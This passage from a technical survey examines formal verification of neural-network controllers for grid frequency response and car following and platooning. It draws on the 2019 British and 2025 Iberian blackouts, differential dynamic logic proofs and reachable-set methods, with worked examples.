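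The rate of change of frequency matters because protection relays disconnect small generators when it is too high. A rapid change can mean that a generator has been cut off from the main grid, where it could endanger people working on the local network. But if the whole grid's frequency is falling quickly, the same relays disconnect healthy generators and make the shortfall worse. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) reports that older relays in Britain acted at only 0.125 Hz per second in 2019. A replacement programme has since raised the threshold for most of them to 1 Hz per second.

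The formula gives an average for the whole grid. Inertia is unevenly spread, and respondents to NESO's consultation worried that frequency in a region with little inertia could change faster than the national average. NESO treats that as a question for separate work. A verification study that models the grid as a single machine can't show these regional differences either.

### Why stability is not enough

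A stable controller brings the frequency to a steady value, but load-shedding relays respond to the lowest value on the way there. Take the same 5% loss and let a quarter of the grid's capacity respond under a 5% droop rule. Write $x$ for the frequency deviation as a share of nominal, $p = 0.05$ for the loss and $m$ for the extra power from the responding units, both as shares of the system rating. With no other damping,

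$$2H\dot x = m - p, \qquad \tau\dot m = -\frac{x}{R} - m,$$

where $\tau$ is the lag of the responding units. $R$ is 0.2 for the grid as a whole, because only a quarter of the capacity responds. This system is stable for any positive $H$, $\tau$ and $R$, and the frequency always settles 1% low, at 49.5 Hz. Solving the equations gives very different low points:

| Inertia constant | Lag of the response | Lowest frequency | Settled frequency |
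|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 s | 48.99 Hz | 49.5 Hz |
| 2 s | 5 s | 48.63 Hz | 49.5 Hz |
| 2 s | 0.5 s | 49.44 Hz | 49.5 Hz |

With low inertia and a slow response, the frequency falls below Britain's 48.8 Hz threshold within four seconds. Relays would then disconnect customers, even though the controller is stable and would have brought the frequency back to a permitted value. Making the response ten times faster prevents this without adding inertia. A Lyapunov function can prove stability in all three cases, but the proof would not distinguish between them unless it also bounded how far the frequency deviates before it settles.

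Cui and colleagues impose stability on their learned controllers as a hard constraint but include the largest frequency deviation in the training score, so training tends to reduce the deviation without guaranteeing any limit. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a frequency limit and closed-loop stability as separate requirements. This is the right way to state the problem, but each requirement then needs its own proof.

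### Power, energy, angles and oscillations

The example assumed that the responding units always had power to spare. In the case that dips to 48.63 Hz, their extra output peaks at about 30% of their capacity before it settles at 20%. If they hold only 15% in reserve, they saturate after replacing 3.75% of the system's power. The loss is 5%, so the stability derived from the equations no longer holds, and the frequency keeps falling at about 0.16 Hz per second until something else intervenes.

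Available energy is a separate limit. A battery that adds 100 MW for 15 minutes delivers 25 MWh and must have stored at least that much. A wind turbine can add power for a few seconds by drawing on the rotation of its blades, but this slows it down. Kamal and colleagues therefore limit the size of the turbine's support signal and how fast it may change in the optimisation that produces their training data, and require the signal to return to zero at the end.

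Synchronism concerns the phase angles between connected areas. The power flowing along a line is proportional to the sine of the angle difference between its ends, so it peaks at 90 degrees. A line that can carry 1,000 MW at 90 degrees carries 500 MW at 30 degrees and 866 MW at 120 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, an area that pulls further ahead sends less power to its neighbour, which lets it pull ahead even more. Protection devices then have to separate the two areas. Cui and colleagues' stability theorem applies only when every connected pair is less than 90 degrees apart. They note that this includes almost all practical situations, but a severe fault can push a pair beyond that limit.

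Oscillations in a large grid can be slow. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the grid oscillated at 0.63 Hz and 0.21 Hz before the 2025 blackout. One cycle at 0.21 Hz takes nearly five seconds, so an oscillation growing by 5% per cycle would take more than a minute to double, far longer than the two-second training runs of Cui and colleagues.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

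National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) and Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reconstruct the last time Britain shed load automatically. National Grid ESO was the grid operator at the time, and Ofgem is the energy regulator.

At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. About 150 MW of small generators disconnected, which was normal for such a strike. But voltage control at the Hornsea offshore wind farm also became unstable, and the farm cut its output by 737 MW. A steam turbine at Little Barford power station shut down too, removing another 244 MW. Within about a second the grid had lost 1,131 MW.

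Inertia at that moment was 210 GVA·s, according to NESO. The formula above then gives a fall of about 0.135 Hz per second, just over the older relays' setting of 0.125 Hz per second. Those relays disconnected a further 350 to 430 MW of working small generators. By the same formula, about 8% more inertia would have kept the average rate below the relays' setting.

National Grid ESO had enough automatic response to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, but it had now lost nearly 1,500 MW. The response still stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, after 25 seconds. The frequency had climbed back to 49.2 Hz when a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 MW. All the response was already in use, so the frequency fell again. As it passed 49 Hz, about 200 MW more was lost, probably because some small generators had protection set to act at that level. At 48.8 Hz the relays disconnected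 892 MW of demand, and the frequency began to recover.

About 1.15 million customers lost power, for up to 45 minutes. Many of the effects came from equipment that reacted badly to low frequency. Twenty-nine of one operator's trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of them could not be restarted without a technician, which blocked lines into two London terminals. Two hospitals lost their supply and switched to backup generators.

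The load shedding reduced demand on the transmission system by only 350 MW, less than the amount of load disconnected. Ofgem takes this as a sign that roughly 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment. Ofgem found no failure by the grid operator that contributed to the outage.

These losses matter for verification because most proofs assume that the disturbance comes from outside the system and has a known maximum size. In this event, the falling frequency caused much of the disturbance. A proof for losses up to 1,000 MW could have been correct without guaranteeing safety that afternoon. To cover such an event, the model would have to include the relays that switch off generation at particular frequencies and rates of frequency change.

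Operators do not try to cover every combination of faults either. NESO secures the grid against the loss of any single large unit and accepts some remaining risk from simultaneous failures. In 2025, after reviewing events since 2019, it raised its upper estimate of how often such failures occur from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. The bound on the disturbance is thus an estimate from experience, and a proof that relies on it is subject to the same uncertainty.

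NESO also simulated the 2019 event with its current response services, and the simulated frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz even when it started at 49.85 Hz.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was far larger. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the demand in both mainland systems. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. A 49-member expert panel investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the panel's conclusions in March 2026.

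Voltage caused this blackout. Keeping voltage within limits depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields of the lines without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes the voltage up, and generators can absorb it to hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* slides (2026) describe several weaknesses in voltage control. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants did not provide the support the rules required. Operators had to switch reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage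 at which generators disconnect.

Earlier that day, operators had damped the oscillations by changing flows on the network. This also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Then generators began to disconnect: 355 MW at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

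The fall in frequency was the last stage of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. At 12:33:19 frequency was falling there, and the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that frequency fell to 48 Hz, which triggered automatic load shedding. The relays worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because load shedding corrects a shortage of power and the cause was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, so it may have raised the voltage further.

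Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise concluded that the problem was reactive power and voltage control, not a lack of inertia. It has an interest in this conclusion because it operated the system that failed, but the panel's account supports it on the role of voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists many interacting causes and calls the event the first of its kind.

In the British event, a shortage of power drove the frequency down, although unstable voltage control at one wind farm contributed to the shortage. In Spain and Portugal, rising voltage disconnected generators, and the frequency then collapsed. A proof about frequency that assumes constant voltages, as Cui and colleagues' does, could not have ruled out the Iberian sequence. Neither event is evidence for or against learned controllers, because the investigators traced both to plant faults, protection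 settings and conventional control.

### Rules for fast response, and learned controllers in use

Britain obtains frequency response partly through connection rules and partly by paying for it. Plants connected since about April 2019 must generally raise their output when the frequency is below 49.5 Hz, if they have spare capacity. Most run at full output, so NESO considers the effect on the grid almost negligible. The matching rule, which requires plants to lower their output when the frequency is high, is more useful because any running plant can do so.

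NESO therefore relies mainly on services it buys at auction. The most important for sudden losses is Dynamic Containment, a fast-acting response. In early 2025, about 5,000 MW of capacity took part in the auctions for this and two related services, and NESO bought around 2,000 MW for each trading period. Because NESO specifies the response, a unit's owner has less freedom than the research papers assume.

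Fast response is also replacing inertia. NESO lowered its minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA·s in 2024 and has proposed 102 GVA·s, which it expects to save £96 million a year. In its model, the risk of load shedding stays at about once in 26 years under the proposed change because extra Dynamic Containment makes up for the lost inertia. A further 200 MW of the service would cost £3.2 million a year and reduce the risk to once in 30 years. NESO also re-simulated a large loss from December 2023 and found that cutting inertia from 172 to 102 GVA·s lowered the minimum frequency by only 0.026 Hz.

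An independent review, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, calls the proposal's general approach sound but criticises its simplified frequency model and lack of detailed validation. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* web page, Ofgem asked for more information in December 2025 and NESO supplied it on 31 March 2026. The regulator had not announced a decision by May 2026. In the European Union, the *NC RfG DC Recommendation* (2023) from ACER, the energy regulators' agency, proposed an amended regulation on how generators connect to the grid.

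It is unclear whether any public grid uses a learned controller for its frequency response, as the research so far offers no example. Cui and colleagues tested their controllers in simulation. Kamal and colleagues did the same in 2026, using a detailed model of a 33-node microgrid with diesel generators and wind turbines.

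## One car following another: proofs with no time limit

At a minimum, a platoon must keep a follower from hitting its leader for the whole trip. A proof by induction can cover a trip of any length. It shows that some condition, called an invariant, holds at the start and that each control step preserves it. For two cars, the invariant can fit on one line.

### A logic for machines that compute and move

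Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for proofs of this kind. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car has a position $p$, which must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds. The safety claim is

$$T>0 \land p>0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(v:=*;\ ?(p+Tv>0);\ t:=0;\ \{p'=v,\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le T\}\big)^*\big]\; p>0.$$

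The part inside the square brackets is a program. The command $v:=*$ gives $v$ any value, and the test $?(p+Tv>0)$ then discards every value that could bring the car to position zero within $T$ seconds. The differential equation in braces describes the car moving at speed $v$ for any time up to $T$. The outer star repeats the whole sequence any number of times. Square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the formula means that a car that starts at a positive position always stays at one, however long the loop runs.

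The invariant here is $p>0$. If it holds before a round and $v$ passes the test, the position at any moment of the round lies between $p$ and $p+Tv$, which are both positive. So the invariant also holds after the round, and by induction after every round.

This program is a control envelope, meaning that it describes every controller whose choices pass the test. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks every step of a proof about an envelope. It can handle differential equations with no closed-form solution, because an invariant argument doesn't require one.

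### From a safe rule to a condition on the network

A neural network is far too large to put through dL's proof rules directly. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead presents VerSAILLE, a method that proves an envelope safe in dL and then uses a neural-network verifier to show that the network never leaves the envelope.

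Their running example is a follower behind a leader that drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ its rate of change (negative when the follower is closing in) and $a$ the relative acceleration, with signs chosen so that braking makes $a$ positive. The follower can brake at $B$. The invariant is

$$p>0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2Bp \ge v^2,$$

which says that full braking would still prevent a collision. A follower that closes in at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 18.75 metres.

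The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration if the gap will still be large enough when the controller next runs, at most $T$ seconds later:

$$p+vT+\tfrac12 aT^2 > \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

If the follower stops closing in partway through the interval, the gap is smallest at that moment rather than at the end, so the envelope then also requires $v^2<2ap$. Suppose the gap in the example is 20 metres and $T$ is 0.1 seconds. Coasting would leave 18.5 metres, but 18.75 are needed, so the envelope forbids it. Braking at 1 m/s² is enough for this one step, although the follower will soon have to brake harder.

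A procedure called ModelPlex turns the proved envelope into plain arithmetic. Given the current gap and speed and the new acceleration, the resulting formula is true if the envelope permits that acceleration. The network must then satisfy

$$\text{invariant}(p,v)\;\rightarrow\;\text{permitted}\big(p,v,g(p,v)\big)$$

for every $p$ and $v$, where $g$ is the network. A verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning a state from which the follower could still stop but in which the network requests a forbidden acceleration. If there is none, every request preserves the invariant, and the induction holds for the network as it did for the envelope. Teuber and colleagues make this rigorous by constructing a dL program that behaves exactly like the network.

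The dL proof covers how the cars move for all values of $B$ and $T$, so the verifier doesn't have to compute any motion, and only the network check has to be rerun after retraining.

### What Mosaic adds

Standard network verifiers can't perform that check because they accept only linear inequalities combined in a fixed way. The cruise-control condition contains $v^2$ and several layers of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues wrote Mosaic to handle such conditions.

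Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight-line pieces. It then divides the input region into tiles, each with a single set of linear input conditions, and sends the verifier one query per tile. Cruise control needs 20 queries, whereas naively expanding the formula could produce about 2,400 combinations of conditions.

The straight lines can create false alarms near the curves. But a ReLU network computes a single linear function around any reported violation, so an exact solver can test the original curved condition there with only $p$ and $v$ as unknowns. For the larger cruise-control network, this step discarded 1,889 false alarms in one run and more than 5,000 in others. It also makes the procedure complete, meaning that Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists in the region.

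### Results for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two controllers by reinforcement learning, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. They checked both controllers, and a retrained version of the larger one, for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds between −200 and 200, with $T=0.1$ and $B=100$. In metres and seconds, this value of $B$ would mean braking at ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the experiment is a test of the method and does not model a real car. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds on a laptop-class processor. Six general-purpose solvers given the whole problem at once produced no answer, and three of them reached a 12-hour limit.

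The larger network failed, choosing unsafe accelerations for about 3% of its inputs. Simulations confirmed that some of these led to crashes. One crash resulted from a bad decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, even though a gap of 3.1 would have been enough to stop.

Mosaic lists every region that contains a violation, so the researchers could target those regions in retraining. In each of two rounds, they started about 13% of the new training runs there. The resulting network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They propose an emergency-braking backup for those cases, so the guarantee with no time limit holds for the network and the backup together. It also holds only while the state stays within the checked ranges. If the leader pulls more than 100 ahead, the proof no longer covers the network's behavior.

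### A highway car whose leader may brake

In their proof for the ABZ 2025 conference's highway case study, Prebet and colleagues drop the generous assumption that the lead car never changes speed. In their model, the lead car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The controlled car reacts at irregular times, at most $T$ seconds apart. Its brakes may vary in strength but always deliver at least a known minimum deceleration, which is no greater than the lead car's hardest braking. Neither car reverses or exceeds a common speed limit.

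For a car that follows at speed, the permitted accelerations are those that respect the RSS distance given earlier, with $T$ as the delay. KeYmaera X proved that, for every choice of the constants, a car that starts with enough room to stop and obeys this rule never hits the car ahead. The prover takes 21 seconds for a supporting proof about the motion, then about 15 seconds for the main part. Like the VerSAILLE example, the model assumes exact measurements and no engine lag, so a requested acceleration takes effect at once.

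That theorem applies to the rule. A further theorem extends the guarantee to any network that meets the corresponding arithmetic condition, but neither of the two networks the team trained met it.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes in the simulator's normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
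| Simulated crashes when the car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Each simulation began at a point that the verifier had already flagged, so the crash counts are not crash rates and don't show that the second network is worse.

The second network's failure is more instructive. The team trained it with frequent emergency braking by the car ahead, and it completed 1,000 test runs against a braking leader without a crash. By the rule of thumb from the opening section, that bounds its failure rate at about 0.3% for starts drawn the same way. The verifier still found thousands of avoidable crashes. A few of the simulated crashes were artefacts. In 181 and 40 cases the car crashed even under full braking, which the theorem rules out, and the researchers traced this to the simulator's coarse time step.

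The simulator caused other problems. Cars in its normal traffic rarely brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond when they did. The agents supplied with the case study also had a "brake" command that only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. The proof therefore did not apply to the supplied agents, so the team had to train its own.

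A network that fails the check can still be used if the same arithmetic condition runs as a monitor in the car. The first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated trips behind a hard-braking leader. It never crashed when a monitor replaced each forbidden action with braking. A shield that instead picked the network's most probable permitted action did equally well. This is probably the paper's most useful result for an engineer with an unverified network, though safety then depends entirely on the model of the cars and the correctness of the monitor's code.

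### The five-second benchmark

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification software, and two-car cruise control is one of its standard problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest edition. The tools in that edition compute reachable sets for a fixed length of time.

In the benchmark, the leader starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s, and the follower drives at about 30 m/s. The leader then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The follower's network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The tools must show that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. This is stricter than requiring no collision. The model also includes the lag between command and acceleration, which the dL models omit.

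The problem is now easy. CORA verified it in 3.2 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 2.9. In the previous edition, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, all five participating tools had succeeded, in times from 0.07 to 27 seconds. (The fastest, immrax, assumed that the network updates its command continuously.)

But the proof covers little of the manoeuvre. After five seconds the leader is still travelling at about 23 m/s and would need roughly another eleven seconds of braking to stop. The starting states are also easy, because the gap is at least 26 metres larger than required.

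Teuber and colleagues tried several such tools on their own cruise-control problem, where the starting states extend to the point at which only full braking can prevent a collision. Even on just 0.009% of the state space, NNV needed 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no verdict. Near that point, there is no margin to absorb overapproximation error.

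Reachable sets can sometimes also give a guarantee with no time limit. If all the states reachable after one more step lie inside the previous step's set, the system can never leave that set, so the computation itself has found an invariant. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this to certify cruise controllers that follow a leader driving at constant speed. The controllers are trained logic circuits that divide the states into cells and apply one fixed acceleration in each, which makes them much easier to analyse than ReLU networks. When the reachable set includes a collision, the method searches backwards for a step at which another action would have avoided it, and changes the controller only in the cells involved.

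All five of their controllers passed after repair. This took about 2 seconds per controller when the method was given the states from which safety can't be guaranteed, and 19 seconds when it had to compute them. Repeatedly retraining and rechecking ReLU networks with the VerSAILLE software took about half an hour on average, but the times are only loosely comparable because the controllers are of different types.

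| Study | Leader | Starting states | Time covered | Did the learned controller pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | constant speed | all from which braking prevents a crash, within set ranges | unlimited | after retraining, except in one small region |
| Prebet and colleagues | any acceleration within limits | all from which braking prevents a crash, within set ranges | unlimited | no |
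| Sasaki and colleagues | one gentle braking manoeuvre | a small set with ample room | 5 seconds | yes |
| Kresse and colleagues | constant speed | about 96% of the safe states in which the gap is closing | unlimited | yes, after repair |

### Adding a third vehicle

Suppose another car joins behind the follower. The VerSAILLE cruise-control proof doesn't directly cover the new car, because it requires a leader at constant speed, and the new car's leader is itself a follower that brakes and accelerates. The highway theorem is more promising, since it permits any behaviour ahead within the limits. If each car obeys the rule towards the car in front, no pair collides, so there are no collisions anywhere in the line. Prebet and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their assumptions. It requires every gap to be large enough for the car ahead to brake as hard as possible.

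Prebet and colleagues also prove a separate theorem for a controlled car with the other car behind it, where the safe reaction is to accelerate. A car in the middle of a platoon can't brake for the car ahead and accelerate away from the car behind at the same time, so the two theorems do not combine. A platoon proof therefore has to make each follower responsible for the gap in front of it.

A network that takes in several vehicles is also harder to check. The highway networks receive data on up to five cars, including their own. The two-car model doesn't cover crashes among the cars ahead, so the researchers rule these out by assuming that each car farther ahead is faster than the one behind it. When a platoon brakes from the front, the cars farther ahead are slower, so even a successful check would have left out the situation that matters most in a platoon. Mosaic's worst-case running time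 also rises with each extra vehicle, which adds at least a position and a speed to the inputs. That time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs.

Older proofs cover longer lines of cars, but for controllers written by hand. Prebet and colleagues cite a 2011 dL proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor for distributed adaptive cruise control, in which each car runs its own controller. Rashid and colleagues cite earlier work on platoons, including a 1998 MIT thesis, that modelled the vehicles as automata moving in discrete steps and left out the differential equations of motion. Their own proofs include those equations and hold for any number of vehicles, but they address string stability, not collisions.

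One of those proofs shows why a platoon needs both kinds of result. For a follower of mass $m$ that keeps a constant gap and responds to position errors with strength $k$, the theorem guarantees that errors shrink only when the disturbance frequency $\omega$ satisfies $\omega^2 > 2k/m$. If $k/m$ is 0.05 per second squared, disturbances with periods longer than about 20 seconds grow from car to car, which pairwise collision proofs do not rule out.

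## Reachable sets for a nine-vehicle platoon and a four-area grid

Proofs that hold for all time get harder with every vehicle that feeds data to the network. Gates and colleagues instead computed where every agent could be after each of only the first few control steps. They tried the method on a nine-vehicle platoon and a four-area grid.

### One step by hand

The method describes each agent by a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each variable in the agent's state. An agent's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours, so the method can compute its next box from its own current box and theirs.

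In the platoon test, each vehicle starts with a gap error within 0.1 metres of zero, a speed between 19.95 and 20.05 m/s and an acceleration within 0.01 m/s² of zero. The desired gap is a fixed number of metres, so over a step of $T = 0.1$ seconds the gap error of vehicle $i$ changes by

$$e_{i,k+1} \approx e_{i,k} + T\,(v_{i-1,k} - v_{i,k}).$$

The spacing error after one 0.1-second step is largest if it starts at 0.1 metres, the vehicle ahead drives at 20.05 m/s and the follower drives at 19.95 m/s. It then reaches $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.11$ metres, and by symmetry the lowest value is −0.11 metres. This calculation leaves out the follower's acceleration during the step, but if the engine time constant is half a second, even the strongest permitted command, 5 m/s², changes the error by less than 2 millimetres.

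The next speed and acceleration are harder to bound because they depend on the network's command, which can differ at every point in the input box. The bound must hold for all of these commands.

### From a network to a list of inequalities

Gates and colleagues adapted the method in *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which was developed for a single system with one neural controller. They start by giving each agent a single network. A grid area with two neighbours has two networks, one for each neighbour, and adds their outputs. To merge them, they place the two networks side by side, feed the area's own state to both, and add the outputs in the last layer. The merged network has 12 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it computes exactly the same command as the original two. A platoon vehicle has only one neighbour, so it already has a single network.

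Two more ReLU layers then clip the command. If the network's output is $y$ and the limits are $\underline u$ and $\bar u$, they compute

$$p = \max(y-\underline u,\,0), \qquad q = \max(\bar u - \underline u - p,\,0), \qquad u = \bar u - q.$$

With limits of ±5, an output of 7 gives $p = 12$, $q = 0$ and a command of 5. An output of 2 gives $p = 7$, $q = 3$ and a command of 2.

The problem now consists only of boxes and ReLUs, and quadratic inequalities can describe both. A number $x$ lies between $\underline x$ and $\bar x$ exactly when $(x-\underline x)(\bar x - x) \ge 0$. A neuron's output $y$ equals $\max(x,0)$ exactly when $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and $y(x-y) = 0$. A further inequality for each pair of neurons encodes that a ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input.

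A solver bounds a face of the next box, such as the highest possible speed, by searching for weights on these inequalities. The weighted sum must imply the bound, leaving only squares, which can't be negative. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the weights must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Standard software solves such problems reliably when the matrix is small.

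A system with one state and one neuron shows how this works. Suppose $x_{k+1} = 0.75x - y$, where the command is $y = \max(x,0)$ and $x$ starts between −1 and 3. The following identity holds for all $x$ and $y$:

$$0.75x - y + 0.875 = \tfrac18(x+1)(3-x) + \tfrac12\,y(x-y) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x}{2}-y+1\right)^2.$$

The first term on the right is non-negative for every permitted $x$, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the third is a square, so the next state is never below −0.875. The solver finds the weights ⅛ and ½.

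The bound is correct but not exact. The lowest value this system can reach is −0.75, from either end of the starting range, and no other choice of weights brings the bound closer than −0.875. This contradicts the claim in Gates and colleagues' main theorem that the method finds the tightest polytope (a shape with flat faces) around the reachable set. They prove only that the polytope contains the reachable set, which is enough for safety, but the looseness carries over into the next step. Hu and colleagues describe their program more accurately, as a relaxation of the problem of finding the smallest set. The user also fixes the directions of the faces in advance, and a slanted shape might fit more closely than a box.

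Each platoon vehicle has three state variables, so the box that bounds its reachable states has six faces. Each face requires one semidefinite program per step, which makes 270 programs for nine vehicles over five steps. The grid test requires 96. The boxes from one step become the starting boxes for the next.

### Why splitting is faster

The alternative is to treat the whole platoon as one large system and apply Reach-SDP to it directly. Gates and colleagues timed both approaches:

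| Vehicles | Split by vehicle | Undivided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 s | 4.01 s |
| 2 | 7.04 s | 75.39 s |
| 3 | 11.60 s | 562.94 s |
| 4 | 14.17 s | 3,636.62 s |
| 5 | 20.82 s | 41,025.05 s |

For five vehicles, the undivided method took more than 11 hours, nearly 2,000 times as long. The size of the matrices explains the difference. For one vehicle, the matrix has 39 rows: six for state variables (the vehicle's own and its neighbour's), 30 for neurons, two for saturation neurons and one for a constant. For five vehicles together, it has 176 rows. The number of neuron pairs, each with its own weight in Hu and colleagues' formulation, rises from 496 to 12,720.

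When the problem is split by vehicle, the matrices stay the same size however long the platoon is. The total time grows by about 4 seconds per vehicle, so nine vehicles should take well under a minute. Within a step, the vehicles' problems are independent of each other, so several computers could solve them at once.

### What separate boxes lose

The bound of 0.11 metres is essentially exact for a single follower, but the followers can't all reach their bounds together. For example, vehicle 3 would have to drive at 19.95 m/s to widen the gap in front of it fastest and, at the same time, at 20.05 m/s to widen the gap behind it fastest. The eight gap errors add up to at most 0.8 metres at the start. Their sum changes by $0.1(v_1 - v_9)$ in one step, because the speeds in between cancel. The sum is therefore at most 0.81 metres after that step, whereas adding the eight separate bounds gives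 0.88 metres.

This loss grows over time. Suppose the lead vehicle holds a constant speed in the same range and the follower's controller halves the speed difference at every step. The difference is at most 0.1 m/s, then 0.05, then 0.025, so the gap error never exceeds 0.12 metres. But separate boxes do not capture that the two speeds are converging. The follower's new speed is the average of two numbers between 19.95 and 20.05, so its box stays as wide as before, and the method must still allow for a difference of 0.1 m/s. The bound on the gap error therefore grows by 0.01 metres at every step. After five steps it is 0.15 metres, compared with a true maximum of 0.119. After ten seconds it is 1.1 metres, and it keeps growing even though the real system is stable.

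Boxes like these are therefore unlikely to give a guarantee with no time limit. Kresse and colleagues obtained one for two cars by showing that the reachable set eventually stops growing. Here, as long as the boxes allow any appreciable speed difference, each box for the gap error is wider than the one before.

Gates and colleagues report that the undivided method produced the same bounds as theirs. This is expected if it also used a box, because a single box around the whole platoon doesn't represent relations between vehicles either. The loss of accuracy then comes from the boxes rather than the splitting. However, Hu and colleagues' method also accepts ellipsoids and slanted polytopes, which can represent the fact that two speeds stay close together. The timing comparison is convincing, but it doesn't show how much accuracy an undivided method would gain from a better shape.

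### Half a second of a platoon

In the main platoon test, the target speed drops by 2 m/s, and the method computes reachable sets for all nine vehicles over five steps, or half a second. Gates and colleagues plot these sets as boxes for the first three vehicles, and the simulated trajectories stay inside the boxes.

The half-second test is too short to show how the platoon responds. With an engine time constant of half a second, full braking at 5 m/s² would slow the lead vehicle by only 0.9 m/s in that time. The disturbance also travels at most one vehicle per step, because each vehicle's next state depends on the current state of the vehicle ahead. It affects the lead vehicle after one step and the fifth after five. Vehicles 6 to 9 are still undisturbed when the test ends, so the nine-vehicle result shows the effect of the disturbance on only five vehicles.

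The discrete-time model also introduces an error. To treat the vehicles separately, it holds the speed of the vehicle ahead constant during each step. If that vehicle is braking, it travels less far than the model assumes. Over a slowdown of 2 m/s, the shortfall adds up to about $0.1 \times 2/2 = 0.1$ metres, as large as the gap error allowed at the start. This error is unsafe because the real gap is smaller than the computed one.

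A second platoon test allows for 1% uncertainty in the model. The theorem behind it covers every model between a few extreme ones. The inequality that the solver checks depends linearly on the model matrices, so if it holds for the extremes, it also holds for every mixture of them. This test has four extreme cases, and each program has to satisfy all four.

The uncertainty is an odd choice, though. It scales a vehicle's entire state matrix up or down by 1%, including the entry that carries the speed from one step to the next. At 20 m/s, the speed may therefore change by 0.2 m/s per step for no reason, which is equivalent to an acceleration of 2 m/s². An uncertain engine time constant would instead change how quickly the vehicle responds to a command, without affecting a steady speed. The test therefore includes a large disturbance but may not cover the one that engineers worry about most.

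The researchers also did not specify an unsafe set. They present reachable sets as a way to verify that a system avoids certain states, but they give no minimum gap for the platoon. Without the desired gap in metres, readers can't convert a bound on the gap error into a distance between bumpers. By contrast, *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) analyses a four-vehicle benchmark that requires the vehicles to keep a safe distance of 42 metres even if communication fails. That computation took 9 seconds, but the benchmark has no neural controller.

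### Three seconds of a grid

The grid test uses a model of four areas connected in a line. Riverso and Ferrari-Trecate designed the model for comparing secondary-control methods and gave its parameters in *Hycon2 Benchmark* (2012). Power is in per-unit values, which are fractions of a base power. Gates and colleagues lower the load by 0.15 per unit in all four areas at once and follow the grid for three one-second steps. The controllers may change each area's reference power by at most 0.5 to 0.65 per unit.

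This is a severe disturbance. The areas have inertia constants of 8 to 12 seconds, so by the inertia formula given earlier a 50 Hz grid would initially speed up by 0.31 to 0.47 Hz per second. That is close to the limit of 0.5 Hz per second that NESO plans for. But the starting boxes are extremely small:

| State variable | Starting range | Unit in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor angle deviation | ±0.0001 | none stated |
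| Frequency deviation | ±0.0000001 | none stated |
| Mechanical power deviation | ±0.001 | per unit |
| Steam-valve deviation | ±0.001 | per unit |

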